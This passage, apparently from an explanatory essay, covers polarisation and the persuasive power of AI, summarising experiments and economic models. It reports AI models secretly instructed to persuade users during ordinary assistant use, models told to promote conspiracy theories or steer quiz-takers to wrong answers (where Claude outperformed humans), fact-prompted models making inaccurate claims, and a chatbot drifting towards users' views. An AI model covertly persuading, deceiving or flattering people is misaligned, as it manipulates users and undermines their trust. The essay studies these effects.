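This needs strong homophily. In the model, the chance of choosing a partner is proportional to the similarity of the two opinions (from 0 for opposites to 1 for a perfect match) raised to a power *h*. Mäs and Flache ran the model 500 times, with groups of twenty, at each whole value of *h* from 0 to 8. When *h* was below 3, every run ended in consensus. At 3, one run in 500 ended in a split, and the share rose as *h* increased. Dana and Fay, for example, stand a third of the scale apart. With *h* at 3, Dana is about 30 per cent as likely to pick Fay as to pick someone who shares her opinion exactly, and with *h* at 8, about 4 per cent. Occasional contact with the other side does much to prevent a split, because a person who picks up a counterargument passes it on to their friends.

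Mäs and Flache then tested the mechanism with 96 people, mostly young, in groups of eight. The groups discussed by computer where to build a leisure centre between two imaginary towns. Each person started with two arguments for one town and one for the other. They talked first to the three people who leaned the same way, then to the four who leaned the other way. Some groups exchanged only opinions, some only arguments and some both.

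| | Change in polarisation per conversation, like-minded partners | Change per conversation, opposed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | −0.21 (not distinguishable from zero) | −1.01 |
| Arguments only | +1.71 | −2.75 |
| Both | +1.91 | −2.74 |

The camps moved apart when like-minded people exchanged arguments, but when opponents exchanged arguments, the camps came together faster than when they shared only their opinions. Over all seven conversations, the groups that used arguments finished closer together than they had started. The design favoured the theory, because everyone who leaned towards a town had received the same counterargument, so their allies could not give them a new reason against it. The researchers also dropped six of the eighteen sessions because too many participants had not leaned towards the town their arguments supported. In addition, the participants had no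 stake in the leisure centre they were discussing.

### Does contrary evidence backfire?

Dana and Fay met in the middle because each gave the other's arguments full weight. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported that people with firm views don't do this. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms and replies. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse, a pattern called biased assimilation. After reading the same evidence, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

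Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, think the study couldn't show this, because every student read the same mixture of evidence and there was no comparison group to show what effect it had. The students also estimated their own change, and people may be bad at that. Guess and Coppock (2020) gave the mixed evidence to 118 people and analysed the answers as Lord and his colleagues had. They got the same pattern, with supporters reporting a move of 2.58 points in favour and opponents 3.06 against. But the result looks very different once some people read other combinations of studies.

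Guess and Coppock ran three randomized experiments. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw evidence on gun control shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage, and 686 read death penalty studies that pointed one way, the other way, both ways or neither (the last two counts follow *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*). Of 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction of the evidence and 11 were statistically significant. Among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty, people who read two studies in favour of deterrence believed in it about one point more, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two against. The gun control evidence hardly changed anyone's views. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) concludes from 20 survey experiments that persuasive effects are positive, small,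 similar across people and lasting.

The two sides can still disagree about the quality of a study, but someone who calls a study weak can learn a little from it. Averages can also hide a few people whose views harden. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* found that genuine polarisation from mixed evidence occurs, but infrequently.

Evidence can move both sides of a dispute in the same direction without bringing them closer together. In the minimum wage experiment, among people who saw one video on each side, supporters of a higher wage wanted about $12.00 an hour and opponents about $6.90, a gap of $5.10. Two videos in favour raised both figures but raised the supporters' more, so the gap grew to about $6.00. Two videos against lowered both and shrank the gap to about $3.80. On a seven-point question about whether to raise the wage at all, both pairs of videos narrowed the gap, perhaps because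 supporters were already near the top of the scale. The opponents' changes in dollars are too imprecise to be strong evidence.

Defenders of the older view reasonably objected that people may harden only on the issues they care about most. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked participants to name such an issue and had the language model GPT-3 write arguments about it. In the first of five experiments, 1,782 people read four arguments for their position, four against, or two of each. Those who read opposing arguments criticised them more and spent longer on them, but their positions barely differed from those of people who had read only supporting ones. Longer opposing arguments in the first person weakened attitudes slightly. Participants' certainty had averaged 97 out of 100 at the start of the first experiment, which left almost no room to measure hardening, so Velez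 and Liu built new scales for the last two. Attitudes became more extreme only in those two experiments, when the model attacked people's positions harshly, which suggests that insults harden attitudes and disagreement alone does not.

### What differed between the groups that split and the groups that didn't

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado, in groups of about six, to discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups were liberal and the Colorado Springs groups were conservative. After the discussions, the members of each group agreed more with one another, but the Boulder groups had moved further left and the Colorado Springs groups further right, which widened the gap between them. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues distinguish these two effects as homogenisation,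 a fall in the spread of opinion within a group, and polarisation, a shift of the group's average towards the nearer extreme.

America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll, brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to Texas to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care, in small mixed groups. On the most divisive proposals, Republicans and Democrats mostly moved closer together, and they came to dislike each other less. A control group that stayed at home did not show comparable changes.

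The groups in Texas were mixed and had the usual briefings, experts and moderators of a deliberative poll. The Colorado groups had none of this and talked for minutes per issue rather than for days. Comparing the two events can't show which difference mattered, but other experiments help. Vinokur and Burnstein's students closed most of their gap simply because the groups were evenly divided, which suggests that a group's composition accounts for much of the difference. Materials and moderation seem to matter as well. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä assigned 207 Finns to like-minded or mixed groups to discuss immigration, and gave all of them information and a moderator. The like-minded groups did not move to the extremes, and people who opposed immigration became more tolerant even among fellow opponents. In the theory's terms, a briefing paper can supply counterarguments that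 nobody in the room would have raised. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (2019) reports a large randomised experiment whose outcome was closer to that in Texas than to that in Colorado.

Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom at a nationally representative deliberative event and rated how well people justified their arguments. Well-justified arguments that one participant addressed directly to another consistently predicted changes of opinion. An essay by a stranger or a machine may not have the same effect as the same words spoken in person.

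### What a larger supply of arguments would change

A larger supply of arguments changes very little for Aaronson's ideal reasoners, who can agree after a short exchange however much each of them knows. Real people stay divided because of different priors or distrust, which extra arguments don't remove.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that more evidence helps readers for a while, but too much can make them doubt the source. Their example is a university president who has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there make a candidate for promotion look good, and five make them look better, but at 2,000 the president starts to doubt the journal. An official who receives 2,000 excellent letters about the Track may react the same way, and readers who trusted the letters to different degrees at first will then draw different conclusions from them.

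In persuasive arguments theory, the effect depends on who hears the new arguments. Suppose a language model produces four more good arguments for each side. If Dana and Eli hear only those for closing the road, they know eight for and one against, and their opinion rises from +0.60 to +0.78. Fay and Gus move just as far the other way. If all four neighbours hear everything, they still end up at zero. Like-minded people usually run out of new things to tell each other, and Mäs and Flache note that their mechanism needs a pool of arguments much larger than one person can keep in mind. A model that kept supplying new arguments would remove that limit. Even so, they varied the size of the pool along with their other settings and found no combination in which weak homophily led to a lasting split. The larger danger is that people will ask the model mostly for arguments on their own side, which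 would expose each of them to the same kind of one-sided discussion as the Boulder groups.

If the model instead adds four arguments for closing the road and none for keeping it, and everyone hears all twelve, all four neighbours arrive at +0.33. They agree completely, but they would have agreed on the opposite view if the extra arguments had favoured keeping the road.

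## How far does machine argument move people, and does tailoring help?

The effect of a larger supply of arguments on a group depends partly on how far a machine-written argument moves its reader. Researchers usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 after they have read or discussed an argument for it. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between their average rating and that of a control group that was given no such argument.

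### Against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with the best human persuaders the researchers could recruit. Its four preregistered experiments produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for one of ten positions on British policy. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

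| Human persuaders | Background | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | A representative sample of online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | The top performers among 1,154 online workers, after four rounds | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

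The canvassers took part in the third experiment and the other groups in the first. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They were still much less persuasive than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the human group.

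In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. People may be harder to persuade when more than £1 is at stake. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour, but these did not track the effects on attitudes, so a conversation that changes someone's mind won't necessarily get them to act.

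### The advantage of saying more

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half. Over the median of six exchanges, that comes to nearly 1,800 words from the AI and a little over 300 from a debater.

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

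The researchers also limited some of the AI's conversations to the debaters' average length and speed. In these, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way. Sentence for sentence, the AI was probably about as persuasive as a very well-prepared human, and it won because it could say much more in the same 15 minutes.

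The extra words seem to have persuaded people because they carried more information. The limits on length and speed cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the argument's strength and how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points each, while their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

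That figure is a correlation between group averages, and the limits slowed the AI's replies as well as shortening them. Readers of long, instant replies may have had less chance to think of objections. Either way, the AI needed people to spend time reading its messages to gain its advantage. At an ordinary reading speed, 1,800 words take seven or eight minutes, and the participants were paid for their time.

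An earlier and larger project also suggests that information makes models more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They randomly varied the models' instructions on how to persuade. An instruction to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Instructions based on moral appeals, or on the patient, empathetic conversations that some canvassers use, did worse than the basic instruction. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

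The information was often wrong. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate overall. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings they tested would produce an effect of 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims per conversation, 16 per cent of them inaccurate.

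Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to find many claims probably runs out of good ones. Readers are also bad at detecting false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought that partner had lied.

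Not every study finds that asking models for facts makes them more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same instruction to seven newer models, in experiments with 19,145 people on immigration and the minimum wage. On average it made no difference, but GPT-5 became much less persuasive, persuading 11 per cent of participants instead of 20 (both net of a control group). Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others.

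The two sets of findings may be compatible. Chen, Kalla and Le rated how prominent evidence was in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5, but did not count claims. Their chatbots also wrote a median of about 750 words per conversation, less than half as much as the AI in the contest with the debaters. An instruction to use facts may have changed what these models wrote about without much increasing the number of claims they made. The case for abundance is better supported by the experiment that limited the AI's length and speed than by the effects of any instruction.

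### What does tailoring add?

A model can write a different argument for every reader at almost no cost. Tailoring means adapting an argument to what is known about the reader, such as their age, party or stated reasons. A campaign against sealing the Bloomfield Track could warn Ben about coaches and tell Cara that a sealed road would never be closed.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared tailoring with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

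| Change | Added persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Having open models choose, from a dozen candidate replies, the one that a second model predicts will persuade most | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using a model trained with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
| Tailoring to the participant | 0.43 |

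The researchers tried three kinds of tailoring. All three used participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and two also used facts such as age and party. None added more than a point. But the untailored models could also respond to anything participants typed, so the 0.43 points measure the benefit of knowing about people in advance, beyond what a model learns by talking to them.

Tailoring may not help even in a single written message, where knowing about the reader in advance might matter more because the message can't adapt. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four issues. Messages tailored to the reader's demographic and political traits had an average effect of 4.8 points, and untailored ones 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance.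 Telling the model more about the reader didn't help. Messages written for the wrong kind of person had an effect of 3.1 points, significantly less than the untailored ones, so tailoring with poor data could make a campaign less persuasive.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may be the same for most people. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have relied on a crude stereotype of what, say, an older Democrat thinks. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a single generic one.

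Other researchers have found gains from tailoring, usually to personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote effective advertisements, political appeals and health messages to match readers' personality traits or moral values. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that political advertisements were more effective when matched to personality. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected to find no gain, because they had used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological ones.

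In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that these are the facts campaigns actually have. They added that their own study used a large sample and measured attitude change directly, strengths that several of the studies with positive results lacked. Readers may well find a matched message more appealing without being more persuaded by it.

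The result that seemed to favour tailoring most strongly has weakened. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents were given six facts about the participant, such as gender, education and politics. Participants who faced GPT-4 with these facts had 81 per cent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who faced a human without them. The researchers also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the facts than without them, but they had miscalculated that comparison and published an *Author Correction* in September 2026. The corrected estimate is a 49 per cent advantage, with a margin of error running from slightly below zero to 128 per cent, so tailoring may have had no effect or a large one.

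This design also gave tailoring more opportunity to affect the outcome. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it could not persuade people by making many claims. Someone who can make one point has more reason to choose it carefully than someone who can make 37. Tailoring might therefore be more useful where a public body limits the length of submissions than it was in the long conversations.

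The effect of tailoring also depends on how well the appeal matches its audience. In the two studies of charity appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), appeals tailored to the wrong demographic group did worst. Appeals tailored to the right group beat generic ones only in the second study, where the people writing appeals addressed their own group. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that much of the disagreement in this field comes from differences in method, since some researchers tailor to people's initial preferences and others to demographic facts.

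Personal information about a reader can also shift a model's position towards the reader's. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people either discussed controversial topics with a chatbot that started with its own position or read its statement. The participants' opinions hardly changed, while the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. Both shifts were larger when the chatbot had personal information about the participant. Developers train models to satisfy users, which may conflict with an instruction to change users' minds.

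### From matching campaign advertisements to beating them

In two experiments with 10,417 people, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including ordinary 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 2025). Findings about persuasion become outdated quickly, and these chatbots ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

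By August 2025, that had changed. Chen, Kalla and Le found that four newer models increased support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault left the screen blank when the minimum wage advertisement should have played, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a result from the earlier study. In a second experiment that November, the effects ranged from 12 points for Grok 4 to 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

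Better models are the obvious explanation for the improvement, but the chatbots also had different instructions and wrote more. In the 2025 study, the researchers drew on training materials for canvassers and told the chatbots to listen, show compassion and build rapport. Those chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. In August 2025, the newer models had either simpler instructions or the instruction to use facts, and wrote about 600 words. Some of the improvement may have come from writing more and from dropping the empathetic instructions, which did worse than a bare instruction in the larger British project.

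### Getting people to listen

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to read the argument, whereas campaigns have to pay for people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025 that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But they also thought that traditional campaigns were much easier to expand, because few voters will choose to argue with a chatbot.

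Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built an assistant and gave it to 3,160 registered voters for eight weeks. Some participants had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others had an ordinary version, and some of this group had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

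Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects correspond to shifts of roughly 1 and 21 percentage points.

The subject came up in only about 3 per cent of conversations, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, and four in ten participants never encountered it. But rarity was not the whole explanation, because participants whose habits gave the assistant more chances to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. A passing mention was typically 54 words long, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open conversation. Participants also rated the secretly instructed assistant as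 slightly more biased, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that perceived bias weakens an AI's influence.

Group members who have agreed to read one another's arguments, and officials who must read submissions, are more like the participants in the open conversation than like people asking a chatbot for a recipe. The low figure for hidden persuasion is therefore less reassuring for consultations than for elections, at least until there are too many submissions to read carefully.

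### How long does it last?

In the 2025 study of chatbots and videos, the chatbots' effect on a five-point scale of support for immigrants fell from 0.36 to 0.21 after five weeks, so more than half remained. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

Most of the effect fades within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to the people who had talked with AIs, debaters and canvassers, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. People who had talked to either an AI or a canvasser about Save the Children were no longer measurably more generous after four and a half months.

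Most of the effect of a single conversation therefore fades, though people who hear the same arguments repeatedly might retain more of it. A group that votes the day after a burst of persuasion could adopt a policy that fewer of its members would support by the following year.

### The same technique in both directions

Conspiracy theories are a hard test for persuasion because many believers have already heard the objections. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the conversations still worked when participants thought the AI was human, so people don't seem to be persuaded merely because they trust a machine. For theories about health, Ballot, van de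 Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite being recognised as AI.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models instructed to promote a conspiracy theory raised belief in it, and that on average debunking had no built-in advantage over promotion. However, debunking produced more of the very large changes of mind, and it shifted what people were willing to post on social media about three times as much. One model refused most requests to promote the theories. A later correction could also undo the harm.

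*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared honest and dishonest persuasion by the same model. People took a ten-question quiz for money while a partner tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned more by succeeding. People chose the right answer 89 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it and 85 per cent when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 46 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it and 35 per cent when a human did. Both were more successful when arguing for right answers, but Claude's lead over humans was larger when it was misleading people. Claude's influence faded during the quiz, while the humans' did not, perhaps because people noticed that some of Claude's advice was bad.

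In both sets of experiments, the model's instructions largely determined which way people moved.

### What an average leaves out

These experiments pair one persuader with one listener and report the average change. That average is a poor guide to whether a group's members would come closer together, since people can move the same way without closing the gap, as happened with the minimum wage videos. Suppose two neighbours rate the closure of the Track at 30 and 70, and the average shift is 13 points. If both move 13 points in the same direction, they remain 40 points apart. If only one moves, by 26 points, the gap could shrink to 14 or grow to 66.

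When everyone hears the same case in conversations with AI, opponents of a position tend to move further than its supporters, so the gap between them is more likely to shrink. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings had an effect of 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 15.9 points among all participants, though supporters also have less room to move up the scale.

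Nobody in these experiments had to reach agreement with anyone else, and large individual changes can leave a group almost as divided as before. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued against whatever each participant believed. It persuaded about 26 per cent of a policy's opponents and about 12 per cent of its supporters to give up their side. In a group of 100 people split evenly, that would mean 13 opponents and six supporters changing sides. Nineteen people would have moved, but the policy would have only 57 supporters instead of 50.

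## What happens when every side can argue by machine?

In most persuasion experiments, each participant hears one persuader argue for one side. In a real dispute, both sides can use a language model. If tour operators use one to argue for keeping the Bloomfield Track open, conservationists can use another to argue for closing it. How this affects the gap between their supporters depends largely on which side's arguments each group hears.

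### Two camps forty points apart

Suppose half of a group rates the closure of the Track at 30 on a 100-point scale and the other half rates it at 70. Suppose also that each sender shifts each listener's rating by 10 points, and that opposing arguments cancel out. This shift is slightly smaller than the 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured immediately after a conversation with an AI.

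| Who hears what | Lower camp | Upper camp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears one sender, who favours closure | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Everyone hears both senders | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Each camp hears only its own side's sender | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Each camp hears only the other side's sender | 40 | 60 | 20 |

Nobody crosses the midpoint in any of these cases, so a yes-or-no vote would end in a tie in each, even though the gap varies threefold.

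More generally, let *s* be the number of points by which an argument moves its hearers, *a* the share of each camp that hears its own side's sender, and *b* the share that hears the other side's. The gap is 40 + 2*s*(*a* − *b*). If *s* is 10, everyone hears their own side and half also hear the other, the gap grows to 50. Better persuaders raise *s*, which magnifies the effect of any difference between *a* and *b*. If people hear both sides equally, the gap stays at 40 however persuasive the machines are.

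Researchers can arrange for people to hear the other side. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model always argued against the participant's original view. Campaigns can't assign listeners, because people can refuse to talk to an openly partisan machine, and those who oppose its side seem more likely to refuse than those who support it. An election campaign may therefore fit the third row of the table better, while officials who have to read every submission belong in the second.

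### When rivals have to reveal the facts

The table treats each argument as a push in one direction or the other. Economists have a more hopeful theory, in which rival arguments reveal facts. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who care only about winning.

Suppose the tour operators and the conservationists both have the same wildlife survey, and a council must decide what to do about the Track. Either side can withhold the survey but not forge it. If it found harm, the conservationists will publish it, and if it found none, the operators will. The council therefore learns the result even if it is too trusting to wonder why one side is silent. If only the operators had the survey, a trusting council would learn the result only if the survey found no harm.

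Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, study senders who don't yet know the facts. Each publicly picks an investigation, sees the result in private and sends the listener a message about it that the listener can verify. A sender can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away, so no outcome can last if some sender would prefer a more informative one. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that the set of possible outcomes doesn't become less informative when senders stop colluding, when more of them join or when their interests move further apart. All the facts come out if some of the senders are in a zero-sum contest and their payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear in the listener's beliefs. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) reaches a similar result for senders who each want the listener to choose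 their own proposal. Each discloses more as rivals join, and disclosure approaches completeness as the number of rivals grows.

Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, tested the theory on people in a laboratory. A receiver had to guess the colour of a ball drawn from a box of three red and seven blue balls. A sender, who earned money whenever the guess was red, chose a detector to report the colour. With a perfect detector, the receiver guesses red 30 per cent of the time. The sender can do better with a biased detector that reports every red ball correctly but also reports a fifth of the blue balls as red. This detector reports red 44 per cent of the time, and because 68 per cent of those reports are right, the receiver should guess red each time.

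In the other version, a second sender earned money when the receiver guessed blue. This sender saw the first sender's report and could answer it with a detector biased the opposite way. If the first sender uses the biased detector and the second responds well, the receiver should guess red only 24 per cent of the time. The first sender would do better with a perfect detector, which yields 30 per cent, and so should choose accuracy.

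Receivers got significantly more information from two senders than from one, and they earned more. But they still got much less than full information, and first senders still favoured the biased detector. Most of the improvement came from having a second source, and less from greater accuracy in the first. Second senders didn't always counter a biased report, and receivers didn't always listen when they did, so first senders earned as much from the biased detector as from the perfect one.

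The theory depends on assumptions that machine-generated argument may not meet. Wu and Ye's receivers knew exactly how biased each detector was, and nobody could forge a report. Readers of AI-written arguments, however, are bad at spotting false claims. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that investigations take no money or effort. Language models have made it easy to write about a wildlife survey, but someone still has to count the animals.

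The listener must also take in everything the senders reveal. Wu and Ye cite an experiment by Battaglini and colleagues in which a legislature did not get significantly more information from several committees than from one, apparently because the extra information confused it. Rivals will also reveal only what at least one of them wants known. If the operators and the conservationists both take money from the same mining company, neither is likely to mention it.

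Even if all the assumptions hold, full disclosure settles only disagreements about facts. It would bring together people who think the road harms the forest and people who think it helps. But people who agree about the harm and put local access first would still want the road.

### When a divided public is useful

Kunievsky (2025) is less optimistic. In *Polarization by Design*, he asks what opinions a powerful persuader would choose for the public.

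The persuader in Kunievsky's model is an elite, such as a governing party, which has to choose between two policies in each period. Circumstances determine which one it wants, and it can't be sure which it will want next. To enact a policy, it needs the support of half the public. It can pay to raise or lower that support, but the cost rises faster than the distance, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10. Opinion then stays where the elite has put it. Kunievsky uses "polarisation" to mean how close the public is to an even split, so a public divided 50–50 is as polarised as possible, even if the two halves' views are only slightly different.

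Suppose that the governing party and 80 per cent of the public want to keep the Track open this year. There is an even chance that the party will want to close it next year. Moving support by *x* percentage points costs *x*², and getting its way in either year is worth 1,600 to the party.

If the party does nothing now, it has an even chance of needing to move support by 30 points next year at a cost of 900, so its expected cost is 450. It can instead spend 100 now to reduce support for its own policy to 70 per cent. The road still stays open this year, and the party has an even chance of having to spend 400 next year, so its expected total cost is 300. The party therefore saves money by weakening a majority that agrees with it, because it may need to overturn that majority later.

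Kunievsky proves that whenever a lone elite shifts opinion, it does so towards an even split. Even a government that only wants the best policy has an incentive to do this if it expects the evidence to change.

Kunievsky argues that cheaper persuasion speeds up this movement. His proof assumes that persuasion costs less today while the value of each future level of support stays the same. But if persuasion will also be cheaper next year, preparing for next year is less valuable. In the example, halving both years' costs leaves the best first move at 10 points. His numerical results, in which a lone elite with cheaper persuasion intervenes from a much wider range of starting points, are better evidence for the claim.

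The incentives change if a rival party, which always wants the opposite policy, will be in power next year. The rival would pay up to 1,600 to get its way, enough to move support by 40 points. It could therefore overturn a majority of 80 per cent, but overturning one of 90 per cent wouldn't be worth the money. The governing party now does best to spend 100 on raising support from 80 to 90 per cent. If the governing party still wants the road open next year, the rival would want it closed but will leave it open. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". With the same public and the same costs, a party pushes towards division if it expects to stay in power and towards unanimity if it expects to lose power.

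Cheaper persuasion makes a majority harder to protect from a rival. If persuasion becomes 36 per cent cheaper, the rival can afford to move support by 50 points, so only unanimous support is safe. If it becomes cheaper still, no majority is safe. This helps explain why cheaper persuasion can reduce polarisation in Kunievsky's two-period model of rivals but increases it in his long-run simulations. When costs are very low, neither side can deter the other, and both return the public to an even split.

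These results depend on several assumptions. The lone elite divides the public because it doesn't know what it will want later, but many parties and campaign groups want the same thing every year. The model also assumes that each further shift in opinion costs more than the last. If the cost were proportional to the distance, the party in the example would spend 10 now for an even chance of saving 10 later, which isn't worth it. Opinion also has to stay where the elite moves it, but the persuasive effect of a single conversation with an AI mostly fades within a year. Finally, only the party in power can persuade anyone, so the two sides never argue at the same time. The model also leaves out the possibility that the public grows suspicious of what it hears.

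### When anything can sound convincing

People who keep hearing excellent arguments for opposite conclusions may stop responding to arguments. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted in 2019) defends this reaction. When Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world, it seemed obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories contradicted one another even though each seemed practically proven. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to trust the professors.

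Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If people can make a convincing case for 90 per cent of true claims but only 30 per cent of false ones, then by the rules of probability, hearing a convincing case should raise the reader's estimate to 75 per cent. If language models raise those figures to 99 and 90 per cent, the same case should raise the estimate only to 52 per cent. If convincing cases could be made equally often for true and false claims, hearing one should not change the estimate.

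This applies only to how convincing an argument sounds. A reader who can check a claim, or who knows that a source is usually accurate, still has reason to revise their beliefs. Alexander ignores arguments mainly in fields he knows little about and where deceptive arguments are notoriously common. He calls the habit a useful safety valve, but he is glad some people lack it, because only they can discover that a belief everyone shares is wrong.

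When a divided group ignores arguments, the result depends on whom people trust instead. If both camps defer to the same experts, they could move closer together. If they defer to different experts, they stay 40 points apart, and even a sound argument won't narrow the gap.

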